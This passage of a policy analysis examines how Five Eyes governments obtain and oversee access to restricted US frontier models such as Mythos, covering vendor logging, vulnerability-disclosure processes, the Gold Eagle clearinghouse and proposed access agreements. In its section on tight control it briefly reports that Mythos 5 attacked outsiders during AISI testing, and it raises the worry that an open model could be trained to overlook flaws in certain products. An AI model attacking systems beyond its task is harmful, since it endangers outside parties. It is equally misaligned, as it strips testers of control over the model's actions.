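The Five Country Ministerial is a meeting of the ministers responsible for home affairs and security in the five countries. Australia chaired the 2026 meeting in Sydney on 25 and 26 August, and the UK government published the *Five Country Ministerial Communiqué 2026* (2026) on 28 August. The communiqué mostly mentions AI as a tool for crimes such as online fraud and terrorist propaganda, but a short, carefully worded section near the end deals with AI models themselves.

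| What the ministers did | Subject | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Committed | Closer work with industry, including "timely access to frontier models" | Who gets access, to which models and how soon |
| Promised to work together | Safe, secure and responsible use of AI | Any project, budget or deadline |
| Discussed | Which characteristics of a model may call for more government scrutiny | The characteristics, and whether the ministers agreed on any |
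| Shared | Lessons from each country's own tabletop exercises | The lessons, and any plan for a joint exercise |

The ministers made a weak commitment on access. They committed "to deepen collaboration with industry" and gave access as an example of what that collaboration might include, so a government could keep the promise by holding a few meetings with Anthropic. They do not say whether the access is for governments, for hospitals and power companies, or for both. "Frontier models" could equally mean Mythos or Fable, which anyone in the five countries could already buy.

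The talks about models' characteristics could matter more in the long run. The NSA already uses a secret threshold to pick models for American review. If the five governments agreed on which abilities count, a dangerous model could trigger reviews in all five countries at once, and New Zealand would learn from the United States that the model existed. The United States would probably have to tell its partners the NSA's threshold before they could agree. The ministers said only that they "discussed" the subject, so they may not have reached that point.

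Each of the five countries had held its own tabletop exercise, in which officials talk through an invented emergency, and had told the others what it learned. That is useful, but it doesn't test whether the five can act together. If an AI agent spread malicious code through hospitals in three countries overnight, officials would need to know whom to call in the other capitals and who could ask the developer to shut the model down. They can find that out only by rehearsing together. The G7's finance ministers announced in October that they would hold AI exercises as a group, so it is reasonable to expect a joint exercise from the Five Eyes, which is a closer partnership.

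### Six days later

Britain does not seem to have received the timely access that the commitment called for. On 1 September, six days after the Sydney meeting ended, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. The White House request to make British testers wait became public later that month.

The most likely reason for the mismatch is that the people who made the commitment did not control access. The Department of Homeland Security normally represents the United States at these meetings, but the export order had come from the Commerce Department and the request about British testers came from ONCD. The allied home affairs ministers are also not in charge of most of the agencies that would use the models. GCHQ answers to the British foreign secretary, and the Australian and Canadian signals agencies answer to defence ministers.

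The White House backed down within weeks of Britain's objection in September. Published accounts credit Narayan's lobbying and do not mention the communiqué. The communiqué may still have helped, because British diplomats could use it to remind the Americans of what they had agreed to in Sydney.

### A model that all five could use

The closest form of cooperation would be a model on a classified network that analysts from all five countries could log in to. A Canadian analyst could then ask it about a secret British report without sending anything to a company's servers. The agencies would need computers cleared for top secret material and connected across borders, and software that blocked analysts from reports not marked for their country. They would also need a contract that allowed foreign users, but Anthropic built Claude Gov only for American national security customers.

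Some of the computing may be on its way. In July 2024 the Australian government chose Amazon's cloud business to build a top secret cloud for its defence and intelligence agencies, and Amazon already ran one for American intelligence. A common supplier should make it easier to run the same model in both countries, or to let one country's analysts use the other's system, but it does not show that anyone has done either with Mythos. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would offer Mythos 5.2 in Amazon's GovCloud, but GovCloud is not a classified network and the offer is for American public bodies.

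Neither the June statement nor the Sydney communiqué mentions shared computing. This is only weak evidence that the five governments don't share it, since governments seldom describe their classified networks in press releases. Still, the claim that they use a model jointly is much more speculative than the claim that they share findings. The NSA can send a finding to London on its own authority, but sharing Mythos would also require Anthropic's agreement, and the company would have to accept users in five governments whose work it could barely monitor.

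## What an allied agency may do with a model, and who learns of the software flaws it finds

An allied agency that gets a restricted model has to follow the company's usage rules, and the company can usually see whether it does. The company may therefore be the first outsider to learn of a software flaw the agency finds. What happens to the flaw next depends on government procedures that officials wrote when such discoveries were rare.

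### What the companies forbid

Anthropic has one usage policy for all customers but may relax it by contract for a government. *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* allows "carefully selected government entities" to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, but not for disinformation, weapons, censorship, domestic surveillance or "malicious cyber operations". The ban on finding content for a government to censor applies in every country Anthropic serves, according to *Updating our Usage Policy*.

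The exceptions page doesn't limit these contracts to American agencies. Anthropic considers an agency's legal powers, its safeguards against misuse, its willingness to keep talking to the company, and how much independent and democratic oversight it is under. The Five Eyes agencies should do fairly well on oversight. But the page covers only models at AI Safety Level 2, a tier for less dangerous models, and seems to predate Mythos. No allied service has said publicly that it negotiated similar terms for Mythos.

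"Malicious" is the hardest word in the list to interpret. Anthropic has said that American agencies use Claude for cyber operations, according to AI Spectrum India, and the NSA reportedly used Mythos against foreign networks, so the company evidently doesn't count all government hacking as malicious. When Australian ministers approve an operation against a foreign network, it is lawful in Australia but probably a crime in the country where the network is. Anthropic's published terms don't specify which country's law matters.

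OpenAI's policy gives governments more freedom to monitor people than Anthropic's does. It restricts the "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which Gizmodo pointed out may not rule out legal monitoring. Anthropic restricts surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring. If a parliament passes a broader surveillance law, an agency may be allowed to use OpenAI's models in new ways, but it would still have to ask Anthropic for permission to use Claude in those ways.

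### When a government rejects the terms

The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause was looser still, because only American law would have limited how it used the model. Anthropic rejected the clause to keep its bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. There is a good case for the Pentagon's wording, since a government answers to voters and courts, and Anthropic is unelected. A commander who relies on a tool also needs to know that its maker won't object halfway through an operation. Anthropic's bans also have a good case, because legislators wrote much of surveillance law before software could analyze everything an agency collects. American agencies have bought location records from data brokers without a warrant, and a model could use such records to trace the movements of millions of people. A company that foresees this has good reason to refuse the clause, though a statute would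 be a better safeguard than a contract.

Anthropic kept its bans in the dispute but lost the Pentagon as a customer, and the Pentagon lost a model its staff already used. In March a federal court in California granted Anthropic an injunction and called the Pentagon's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", The Next Web reported. By late April White House officials were drafting a way for agencies to get round the supply chain label. Anthropic lost its other case in September.

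A foreign agency would have much less bargaining power than the Pentagon, which could damage Anthropic's business with other federal customers and had three more American companies to turn to. If Britain barred Claude from its government networks, Anthropic would lose some revenue, but the NCSC would lose one of the best tools for finding flaws and would have to apply to another American company for the next best. Britain can at least offer AISI's skill as a tester, and the EU can threaten fines, but New Zealand can do neither.

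This weak position matters less for purely defensive work, because an agency that only wants to repair its own systems has little reason to object to Anthropic's bans. It would matter most if an ally wanted a model for espionage, the use Anthropic is most cautious about approving.

### What the company can see

Suppose analysts at the Australian Signals Directorate ask Mythos to study telephone exchange software that only a few foreign operators use. In their first prompts, they name the manufacturer and version. A week later they ask for a working exploit, and then for a way to keep it out of the operator's records. Anyone who read all the prompts could guess the target, the method and roughly when the operation would start.

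Anthropic's filters screen for this kind of work because a criminal would ask for the same things, so its staff could find these prompts without any particular interest in Australia. Its safeguards team may review what users type and can suspend an account, according to ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' terms. Anthropic keeps Mythos data for 30 days by default. During that time, an American court could order the company to hand over the records, or a hostile intelligence service could steal them.

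The company has a legitimate reason to keep logs, because someone who stole an Australian analyst's password would look like the analyst until somebody studied the requests. An agency has several ways to reduce what the company sees, but each has a drawback.

| Remedy | What the company still sees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The company deletes prompts as soon as the model has answered | Requests while they are being processed | Nobody can reconstruct what a thief did with a stolen account |
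| Only company staff with an allied security clearance review flagged prompts | Flagged prompts, through a few people | Few such staff exist, and reviews become slower |
| The agency sends only public software and leaves out its purpose | The software and the flaw | The model can't take account of how the agency's own systems are set up |
| The company installs a copy on the ally's classified network | Very little | Expensive computers, and the company must trust the agency |
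| The agency runs an open model on its own machines | Nothing | A weaker model, possibly from a rival power |

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude Gov to allies, but an allied agency can use an open model without anyone's permission. Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, reports that a researcher has already used the Chinese model Kimi K3 to find previously unknown flaws. On an isolated network, such a model couldn't send anything back to China. Its makers could still have trained it to overlook flaws in certain products, and the agency would struggle to detect that.

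Deleting logs quickly is probably enough when an agency is checking a tax authority's code. An agency planning espionage should not use a foreign company's servers at all, whatever the contract's terms on logging.

### One flaw, three choices

Suppose the NCSC uses Mythos 5.2 to examine a device that lets civil servants log in from home. The model finds that an outsider can take control of the device by entering an overlong username. British ministries use thousands of these devices, and so do several governments that GCHQ spies on.

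The NCSC can tell the manufacturer about a flaw, and the manufacturer then writes a fix and sends it to every customer. This protects the most people, but attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw. Customers who are slow to install the fix are then in more danger than before.

Britain can also tell its partners about a flaw before a fix exists. Canada could then disconnect its own affected devices the same day, but under originator control it couldn't warn the manufacturer or a third party without British consent. Each additional agency that knows about the flaw could leak it, and may have its own reasons to want it left unfixed.

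GCHQ may prefer to keep the flaw secret and use it to read a foreign ministry's files. While it does, British hospitals and companies with the same device stay vulnerable, and the NCSC can't fully explain why they should replace it. Secret exploits can also leak. Someone stole EternalBlue from the NSA and published it, and other attackers used it in WannaCry, the malicious program that disrupted British hospitals in 2017.

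Britain decides whether to disclose a software flaw through its Equities Process, in which an "equity" is a flaw that GCHQ knows about. When they first published the process, GCHQ and the NCSC (2018) acknowledged that they do not disclose every flaw they find. A panel of technical experts assesses each flaw, and an Equity Board decides. A senior civil servant, usually from the NCSC, chairs the board. The board can refer difficult cases to the NCSC's chief executive, who in exceptional cases can send them on to GCHQ's director and the foreign secretary.

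By default, the officials tell the manufacturer about the flaw. Tech Monitor quotes Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, as saying there "has to be a very good reason not to". The officials ask what intelligence the flaw could provide, how likely someone else is to find it, and what damage an attacker could do to Britain and its allies. For the login device, the number of British ministries at risk should count heavily in favour of disclosure.

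The United States published its own Vulnerabilities Equities Process in 2017. SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process* found the two countries' principles almost identical, but noted that the NSA runs the secretariat for the American process, while the NCSC, which works on cyber defence, leads the British one. This comparison makes Britain look slightly better than it should, because the NCSC is also part of an intelligence agency, GCHQ.

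### Flaws that come from a partner

If Britain tells the NSA about the flaw in the login device, American officials may never consider whether to disclose it. SecurityWeek reports that each country's process exempts flaws the other has shared. The American charter doesn't go that far, but it allows for agreements with partners that restrict what the US government can disclose. An earlier American policy, *Commercial and Government Information Technology and Industrial Control Product or System Vulnerabilities* (2015), expressly covered flaws that "foreign allies" had disclosed. It was marked SECRET//NOFORN, so those allies could not read it.

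The exemption has a good reason, because GCHQ would stop sharing flaws it was using if the NSA could tell the manufacturer about them. The drawback is that the British board decides for both countries whether to disclose a flaw. It is supposed to consider the risk to allies, but it probably doesn't know how many American hospitals have the device.

Canada's approach is better. When an ally shares a flaw it has already assessed, CSE still makes its own assessment and treats the ally's involvement as one factor among several. Defenders and signals intelligence officials jointly chair its review board, which must reconsider every flaw it keeps secret at least once a year. Canada may still be unable to disclose a flaw that came from a partner, but Canadian officials will have considered the risk to Canadians and can ask the partner to change its decision.

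None of these procedures was designed for a commercial model. Anthropic's logs may contain the flaw before the Equity Board learns of it, and originator control binds governments but not companies. The exceptions page doesn't cover what Anthropic's staff should do if they notice that a customer is keeping a dangerous flaw secret, so an allied agency should settle that in its contract.

### When models find flaws by the thousand

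In 2024, Google's researchers reported the first case of an AI model finding a previously unknown software flaw, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. For most of 2025, such flaws were reported singly or in tens. Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 in open-source software in early 2026, and Mythos then found thousands.

Expert panels can't keep up with that. If the British panel spent one hour on each of 5,000 flaws, it would need about three years of full-time meetings. Officials will have to disclose most flaws automatically and reserve the panel for the few that an intelligence service asks to keep. This would fit Britain's stated default of disclosure. If officials instead kept every flaw until the panel had time to review it, Britain would build up a stockpile of undisclosed flaws.

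Keeping a flaw secret also becomes less worthwhile. Suppose 200 other teams examine the login device's software, and each has a 1% chance of finding the same flaw within a year. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. Many of those teams will use the same model as the NCSC, so the risk could be higher. An agency that can find a replacement in a few days also loses less by disclosing a flaw.

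If manufacturers fix flaws faster, a spy agency may well face more pressure to keep flaws secret, because each one stops working sooner and the agency needs more of them to keep its access to a target. However, faster fixes don't make it safer to keep any single flaw secret.

The shortage of people to write fixes also limits disclosure. Canada's framework lets CSE postpone telling a vendor about a flaw if disclosure would increase the risk to Canadians, and CSE considers whether the vendor can act on the report responsibly. This exception was sensible when it applied to a few neglected products, but it could cover a large share of cases now that vendors receive far more reports than they can handle.

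### The White House clearinghouse

On 14 July 2026 the White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that Trump had ordered in June, to handle this volume of reports. The Treasury manages it with CISA and the Defense Department. A senior official told reporters that participants would use closed models, including Mythos, to look for flaws, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

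Gold Eagle is meant to keep teams from duplicating each other's searches while other programs go unsearched. Anyone can report a flaw through VINCE, an online platform the government runs with Carnegie Mellon University, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Gold Eagle then merges duplicate reports and helps CISA check which flaws are real. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the system sends confirmed flaws to software vendors through the same platform and aims to get information to agencies and infrastructure operators faster. CISA has since introduced a successor, VINCE-NT, which anyone reporting a flaw to CISA has had to use since 17 November, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*.

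*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts doubted Gold Eagle would achieve everything the government had promised, but thought it could help organisations decide what to fix first. Participation is voluntary, and Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, told GovCIO Media & Research (*Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*) that companies might hesitate to report a flaw that has no fix yet, because it is unclear how the law would protect them. Companies that distrust the government can instead use similar programmes run by the Linux Foundation and the security company Chainguard.

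No allied government appears among Gold Eagle's participants. In the June order, published in the Federal Register, Trump named American agencies, the AI industry and infrastructure operators. The July announcement refers to "American critical infrastructure companies" and mentions no foreign partner. ExecutiveGov reports that CISA and four international partners issued guidance to help software makers receive reports of flaws from researchers, but this guidance doesn't give the partners any of Gold Eagle's findings.

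An allied agency can presumably report a flaw, since anyone can, and will get the public fix when everyone else does. But it may not get the earlier warning that American participants receive. The White House has left open how long findings will stay inside the programme, according to Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026). If they stayed there for 60 days, a power company in New York could spend two months protecting itself from a flaw that its neighbour in Ontario, on a connected grid, didn't know about.

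An ally that reports a flaw to the clearinghouse also risks American intelligence agencies using the flaw before the vendor fixes it. The NSA helped set up the clearinghouse, and neither the order nor the announcement rules this out. An ally that mainly wants a quick repair may do better to tell the vendor directly.

### Who checks the agencies

Each of the five countries has watchdogs that can examine how its intelligence services use a model, because the watchdogs' powers cover an agency's activities whatever software it uses.

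| Country | Expert or judicial watchdog | Legislators |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Inspectors general | Intelligence committees of the House and Senate |
| United Kingdom | Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Intelligence and Security Committee |
| Canada | National Security and Intelligence Review Agency | National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians |
| Australia | Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security | Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security |
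| New Zealand | Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security | Intelligence and Security Committee |

Britain has the clearest rule on software flaws. Its commissioner first oversaw the Equities Process at the request of GCHQ's director. *The Equities Process*, from the commissioner's office (IPCO), says this oversight has had a legal basis since December 2022. In Canada, both bodies in the table can review CSE's decisions to keep flaws.

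None of these watchdogs can inspect Anthropic's logs at will. An agency that persuades the company to delete the prompts it receives immediately should keep its own copy, or the agency's inspectors will not be able to tell what it asked the model to do.

The Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council brings together watchdogs from all five countries to compare methods, discuss common problems and look for ways to cooperate on reviews. It can't order an agency to hand over documents or stop an operation, and secrecy rules limit what its members can tell one another. But it could agree on what records an agency should keep when it uses a commercial model, so that inspectors in each country could at least ask the same questions about an operation that crossed their borders.

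Critics of the alliance have long argued that one partner can do for another what the other's own laws forbid. If British law stops GCHQ from collecting something about a person in Leeds, for example, the NSA could collect it and send it to London. Models make a new version of this possible, because GCHQ could ask the NSA to run a British database through Claude Gov, which GCHQ has no contract to use.

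The official position is that an agency's legal duties still apply when a partner does the work. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2023), the British court that hears complaints about the intelligence services, set out the rule that GCHQ may obtain or disclose information only as far as its lawful functions require. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, British officials need a warrant before they ask a foreign government to intercept the communications of someone in Britain. American intelligence agencies may not ask anyone else to do what the executive order governing them forbids. If GCHQ sent the NSA a bulk personal dataset, the UK government's *Bulk personal dataset (BPD) overseas sharing handling arrangements* would require the transfer to be necessary and proportionate.

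On paper, this reply answers the crude version of the objection, but it is less reassuring about rules the public can't see. In 2015 the same tribunal held that Britain's arrangements for receiving intercepted communications from the NSA had been unlawful until 2014, when the government disclosed more about its safeguards. The laws also don't enforce a company's terms of use. If Anthropic forbids the NSA to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, the ban may not cover the NSA's use of Claude on a British database. British watchdogs would judge whether GCHQ could lawfully send that database, but they have no say over Anthropic's contract.

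## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In 2026 allied governments sought the use of American AI models, permission to test them, the results of other people's tests, and early warning of software flaws. The table compares nine arrangements. Companies and governments have rarely published the date of a request, so the waiting times start from the nearest public date.

| Case | Who decided | Kind of access | Legal basis | Conditions | Time from request to access | How it could end |
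|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing's June expansion | Anthropic, after talks with the US government | Remote use of Mythos Preview | Contract | Security requirements, defensive work | Eight weeks from launch | Anthropic closes the account, or Commerce restricts exports |
| June export order | Commerce Department | None for foreigners; in practice none for anyone | Export Control Reform Act, is-informed letter | A licence for any foreign user | 18 days until withdrawal; longer for allies wanting Mythos 5 | Commerce can bring the order back overnight |
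| G7 trusted partner talks | Nobody | None | None | Never agreed | No access | Nothing to withdraw |
| First users of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI and the White House | Remote use for about 20 companies | Voluntary request | Government approval of partners | 13 days until general release | No published rule |
| ENISA | Anthropic; US role unclear | Testing and defensive use of Mythos 5 | Agreement with Anthropic | Defence only | Five months from launch, three from the offer | Anthropic or the US government stops it |
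| AISI | The companies, under White House pressure | Testing before release | Voluntary agreements | Company confidentiality | Usually before release; after it for Mythos 5.1 | An informal White House request |
| Sharing test results | Testing institutes, with company consent | Findings and methods | Agreements between institutes | Confidentiality and secrecy rules | On publication, for most allies | An institute stops sharing |
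| Five Eyes ministers' commitment | Home affairs ministers | A promise of "timely access" | None | None stated | No date | Any government ignores it |
| Gold Eagle | White House | Early warning of flaws | Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary; no ally named | Allies wait for the public fix | No published rule |

An ally needed a company's consent to use or test a model, and US officials could obstruct access. TeckNexus, a minor technology site, reports in *Anthropic Mythos Model* that Anthropic told the European Commission to ask the US administration for permission. If so, the company treated American consent as necessary before any export order existed. Glasswing fits this pattern least well, because Anthropic announced a larger expansion weeks after the White House had opposed a smaller one.

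Allies usually waited weeks or months for access and could lose it in an evening. The United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn’t try to build its own frontier AI. Here’s why* reports that Australia waited two months for Mythos Preview. South Korea, which is outside the Five Eyes, waited no longer. The exception is AISI, which normally received models before launch and regained early access within weeks of losing it.

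No ally had a legal right to use a model. Even the US government's early testing is voluntary, and The Next Web notes that the office responsible has no statutory authority and fewer than 200 staff. The EU comes closest, because the Commission can demand to inspect models sold in Europe, but it can't demand to use them for defence.

Information crossed borders more easily than models did. Gold Eagle fits this pattern least well, because it handles only information and still has no known allied participant.

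### The case for wide access

Supporters of wide access argue that allied systems are connected to American ones, so a flaw that an ally leaves unrepaired endangers everyone. This is true of some systems. Merchant (2026), in *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, cites Pine Gap, an intelligence base in central Australia, as proof that the United States trusts Australia with its most sensitive infrastructure. If hackers got into an Australian contractor that supplied the base, the damage would spread beyond Australia.

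But most allied systems aren't connected in this way. A flaw in a Danish library catalogue, for example, mainly endangers Danish library users. The argument therefore supports access for whoever runs the connected systems, such as a power company or a defence contractor, more strongly than access for every body in an allied country.

It also assumes that access leads to repairs. The German Marshall Fund reports that the average time to fix a flaw fell by about 47% in 2025 as AI scanning spread, although other changes may have contributed. But *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by Louise Marie Hurel of the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that attention to frontier models can distract organisations from weak logins and phishing. An agency without enough people to install last month's updates will get little from a longer list of flaws. Access helps most where an ally runs its own software and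 has staff who can repair it.

### The case for tight control

Each new user raises the chance that a thief or a dishonest employee will misuse the model, by an amount that depends on how many users there already are. Suppose 200 organisations have a model and each has a 0.5% chance a year of such misuse. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one case in a year is about 63%. Adding the cyber agencies of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand at the same risk raises it to 64%. If hostile spies target those agencies so heavily that each has a 5% chance instead, it rises to 70%.

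With only ten existing users, adding the same four agencies at 5% each would raise the probability from 5% to 23%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the argument was much stronger in the first weeks of Glasswing than after the programme had grown to 200 members.

A trusted user can also cause harm by accident. The best evidence is AISI's July incident, in which Mythos 5 attacked outsiders while some of the world's most experienced testers were running it. The evidence of theft is weaker. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but the report came from a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the matter.

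Supporters of tight control add that the model's home country will be blamed for misuse. If someone used a Belgian hospital's account to shut down a port, the port's owners would ask why Washington had allowed the hospital access. But they would ask a similar question if hackers shut down the port through a flaw that American companies had known about for two months. Fear of blame is a reason for care in both granting and withholding access, so it does little to settle how tight control should be.

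Computing power is a harder problem. Leicht argues in *Cut Off* that serving another user of a frontier model costs far more than selling another copy of ordinary software. The newest model stays expensive even as better efficiency makes last year's abilities cheap, and American customers may come first. Leicht also suggests a less respectable motive for delay, which is that an agency holding secret zero-days would want to know which ones a new model can find before others patch them.

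### The case for guaranteed access

Allies want a guarantee that their supply won't stop overnight, but that risk doesn't always prevent a government from planning its defence around a foreign supplier. Allies already depend on American suppliers for some of their most secret work. Amazon will run Australia's top secret cloud, due to open in 2027, and Merchant notes that Australia has no alternative platform at that level of secrecy.

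Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that countries cannot stockpile AI capability as they can many other supplies, such as fuel or spare parts. A country that uses a model on a server in Virginia cannot store the answers it will need next month. The nearest thing to a stockpile is a copy of the weights, which Merchant calls "a depreciating asset" because newer models soon overtake it.

Signed guarantees can also fail. Merchant writes that the United States suspended its technology deal with Britain over unrelated trade disputes. The risk of a sudden cutoff is therefore a better reason to keep a second supplier and an older model in reserve than to rely on a signed guarantee.

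### What a model can do, or what it adds

These arguments stem from a dispute about when a government should control a model at all. Hoefer, a government relations strategist, describes two tests. Officials can ask whether a model has a dangerous ability, or whether it lets an adversary do something that existing models don't.

Anthropic says models weaker than Fable 5 could produce the demonstration that alarmed officials. Officials who judged Fable 5 by its abilities would control it anyway, while those who judged it by what it could do that weaker models couldn't would leave it on sale.

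The case for judging by ability is that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, and proof that it is new may come too late. This test is also easier to run, because officials don't need to know what every other model can do. But almost every frontier model has some sensitive ability. Anthropic warned that the standard behind the June order would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if officials applied it to everyone (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*).

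Judging a model by what it adds is better for allies, because the other test could require a licence for every new model. Officials would have to count speed and cost as additions, because a model that finds in an hour what an older one finds in a week is more dangerous. They would also have to lift the control on a model once a freely available one matched it.

Hoefer doubts that agencies know enough about the world's models to make such comparisons. The doubt is reasonable, but AISI already measures the gap between open and closed models, and CAISI tests models without their safeguards. Hoefer also complains that no published standard connects a test result to a restriction, which is harder to answer.

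### What allied governments have done

Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney gave the best-known warning two days after the June order. He said nobody had done anything wrong, but "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this" (Gillies, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney says US AI restrictions underscore risks*). Carney, who ran Canada's central bank during the 2008 financial crisis, compared dependence on a few models to the risks behind that crisis (Stan, 2026, *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*).

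The order confirmed a worry that Canada's prime minister already had. When he launched the country's AI strategy in early June, he warned that AI could be "weaponised" against Canadians, according to the South China Morning Post's *Canada PM unveils AI strategy, warns of foreign dominance* (2026). Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, was calmer and called the export controls "teething problems", though he wanted Australia to "build some agency" in AI.

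Several allies are trying to build more of their own technology. The EU launched a plan in early June to expand its data centres and chip production, Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* reported. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems and Babcock plans to build what it calls the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model", according to RUSI.

Such projects have a poor record. The United States Studies Centre lists France, Japan, South Korea, India and Switzerland among countries that have invested billions without matching the leading American or Chinese models. Merchant says that France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere are falling further behind and turning to business services. Japan may be doing better than this suggests. Officials told Axios that Japanese and Chinese models had come closer to the frontier than intelligence agencies expected (*Behind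 the Curtain*, 2026).

Money is the main obstacle. The United States Studies Centre expects training one frontier model to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Merchant cites an estimate of about $500 billion for frontier development, which presumably covers far more than one training run. An Australian proposal for government-owned "AI factories" would cost at most A$5 billion over five years, less than 1% of the estimate Merchant cites.

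Open models are a cheaper fallback. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January that China was about six months behind, in line with AISI's estimate for open models. At Anthropic's release pace, six months is roughly two or three versions of Mythos. The German Marshall Fund reports that Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does but are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon.

Merchant thinks a lagging model is too far behind to replace a restricted one. That is probably right against a foreign intelligence service with the newest model, but an open model could be good enough against a criminal gang using the same free download as the defenders. Allies can't count on getting the next open model, though, because its developer may stop giving models away.

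Leicht sees a political danger in national models. A government that has spent hundreds of millions on one may keep waiting for it to catch up, or push its ministries to use it when better models exist. He would still keep a developer such as Mistral going as a shared reserve for European allies. That seems the most sensible use of these projects, as long as governments don't expect the reserve to match frontier models.

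### Proposals for a standing arrangement

The most direct proposal is to exempt trusted countries from export controls on models. Merchant wants such an exemption for Australia, modelled on AUKUS, its defence pact with Britain and the United States. Under AUKUS, American officials certified Australia's export controls as comparable to their own, which made defence trade without licences possible. Britain has reportedly lobbied for a similar arrangement based on a list of approved countries.

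An exemption would probably have protected Australian agencies from the June order. It would not have affected the White House's September request concerning AISI, because that request didn't rely on export law. Merchant therefore also wants agreements with AI companies that promise Australian agencies the same models as American agencies, on time and on classified networks. These would go much further than Australia's existing memorandum with Anthropic, which covers safety work and economic data.

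Merchant hopes to obtain these promises in exchange for things the United States needs. For example, Australia's planned programme would supply 32% of the processed gallium produced outside China, and expanding it could raise Australia's share to 55%. Merchant acknowledges that none of Australia's assets yet gives it enough bargaining power, and New Zealand has even less to offer.

Leicht proposes that an ally offer American companies cheap power for data centres in exchange for guaranteed access to their best models. If the companies broke the agreement, the ally could cut off the power and leave their expensive data centres idle. Merchant rejects such threats as incoherent for a close ally, whose value to Washington depends on trust. Leicht is more convincing about what would deter a company, but Merchant makes the better case about what Canberra would dare to do. Neither plan could prevent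 an emergency order, although Leicht expects companies with money at stake to lobby against one.

RUSI's proposal is less ambitious and could start sooner. Hurel points out that "trusted partner" is a political label that doesn't specify what the partner may do. She wants governments and companies to publish shared levels of access, the criteria for each, and what triggers a review, though publishing these wouldn't oblige anyone to give an ally access. Access would last for a fixed time and cover only what the task requires. She concedes that standards bodies are slow and suggests agreeing on basic disclosure first.

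Other proposals would create a forum for settling disputes. The German Marshall Fund suggests a transatlantic working group on frontier AI, because existing export control bodies need consensus and update their lists slowly. It also reports that the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI asked G7 leaders for a US-led coalition with binding rules, including rules on access. A transatlantic group would leave out Australia and New Zealand unless its members widened it. The US would also have to promise to consult before acting, or the group would meet only after the next shutdown. NATO hasn't provided such a forum. At its July summit in Ankara, the argument stayed "in the corridors", according to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026).

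Washington already has its own forum, Pax Silica, a State Department initiative on technology supply chains. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, and notes complaints that the initiative is non-binding, lacks focus and leaves out Canada. 박 (2026), in *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결*, reported that members including Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea signed a declaration in November on protecting sensitive AI technology from hostile powers. They will set up working groups, but 박 mentions no right to use anyone's models. The signatories have a fair reason to ask for access in return, because they have accepted a duty to guard the technology.

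The most far-reaching plan came before Mythos. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together in a public-private partnership, which allies would join to get access to advanced chips. Allies could then have a say from the beginning in who uses a model. But American companies already have the models, and the US government would have to give up a control it used twice in 2026.
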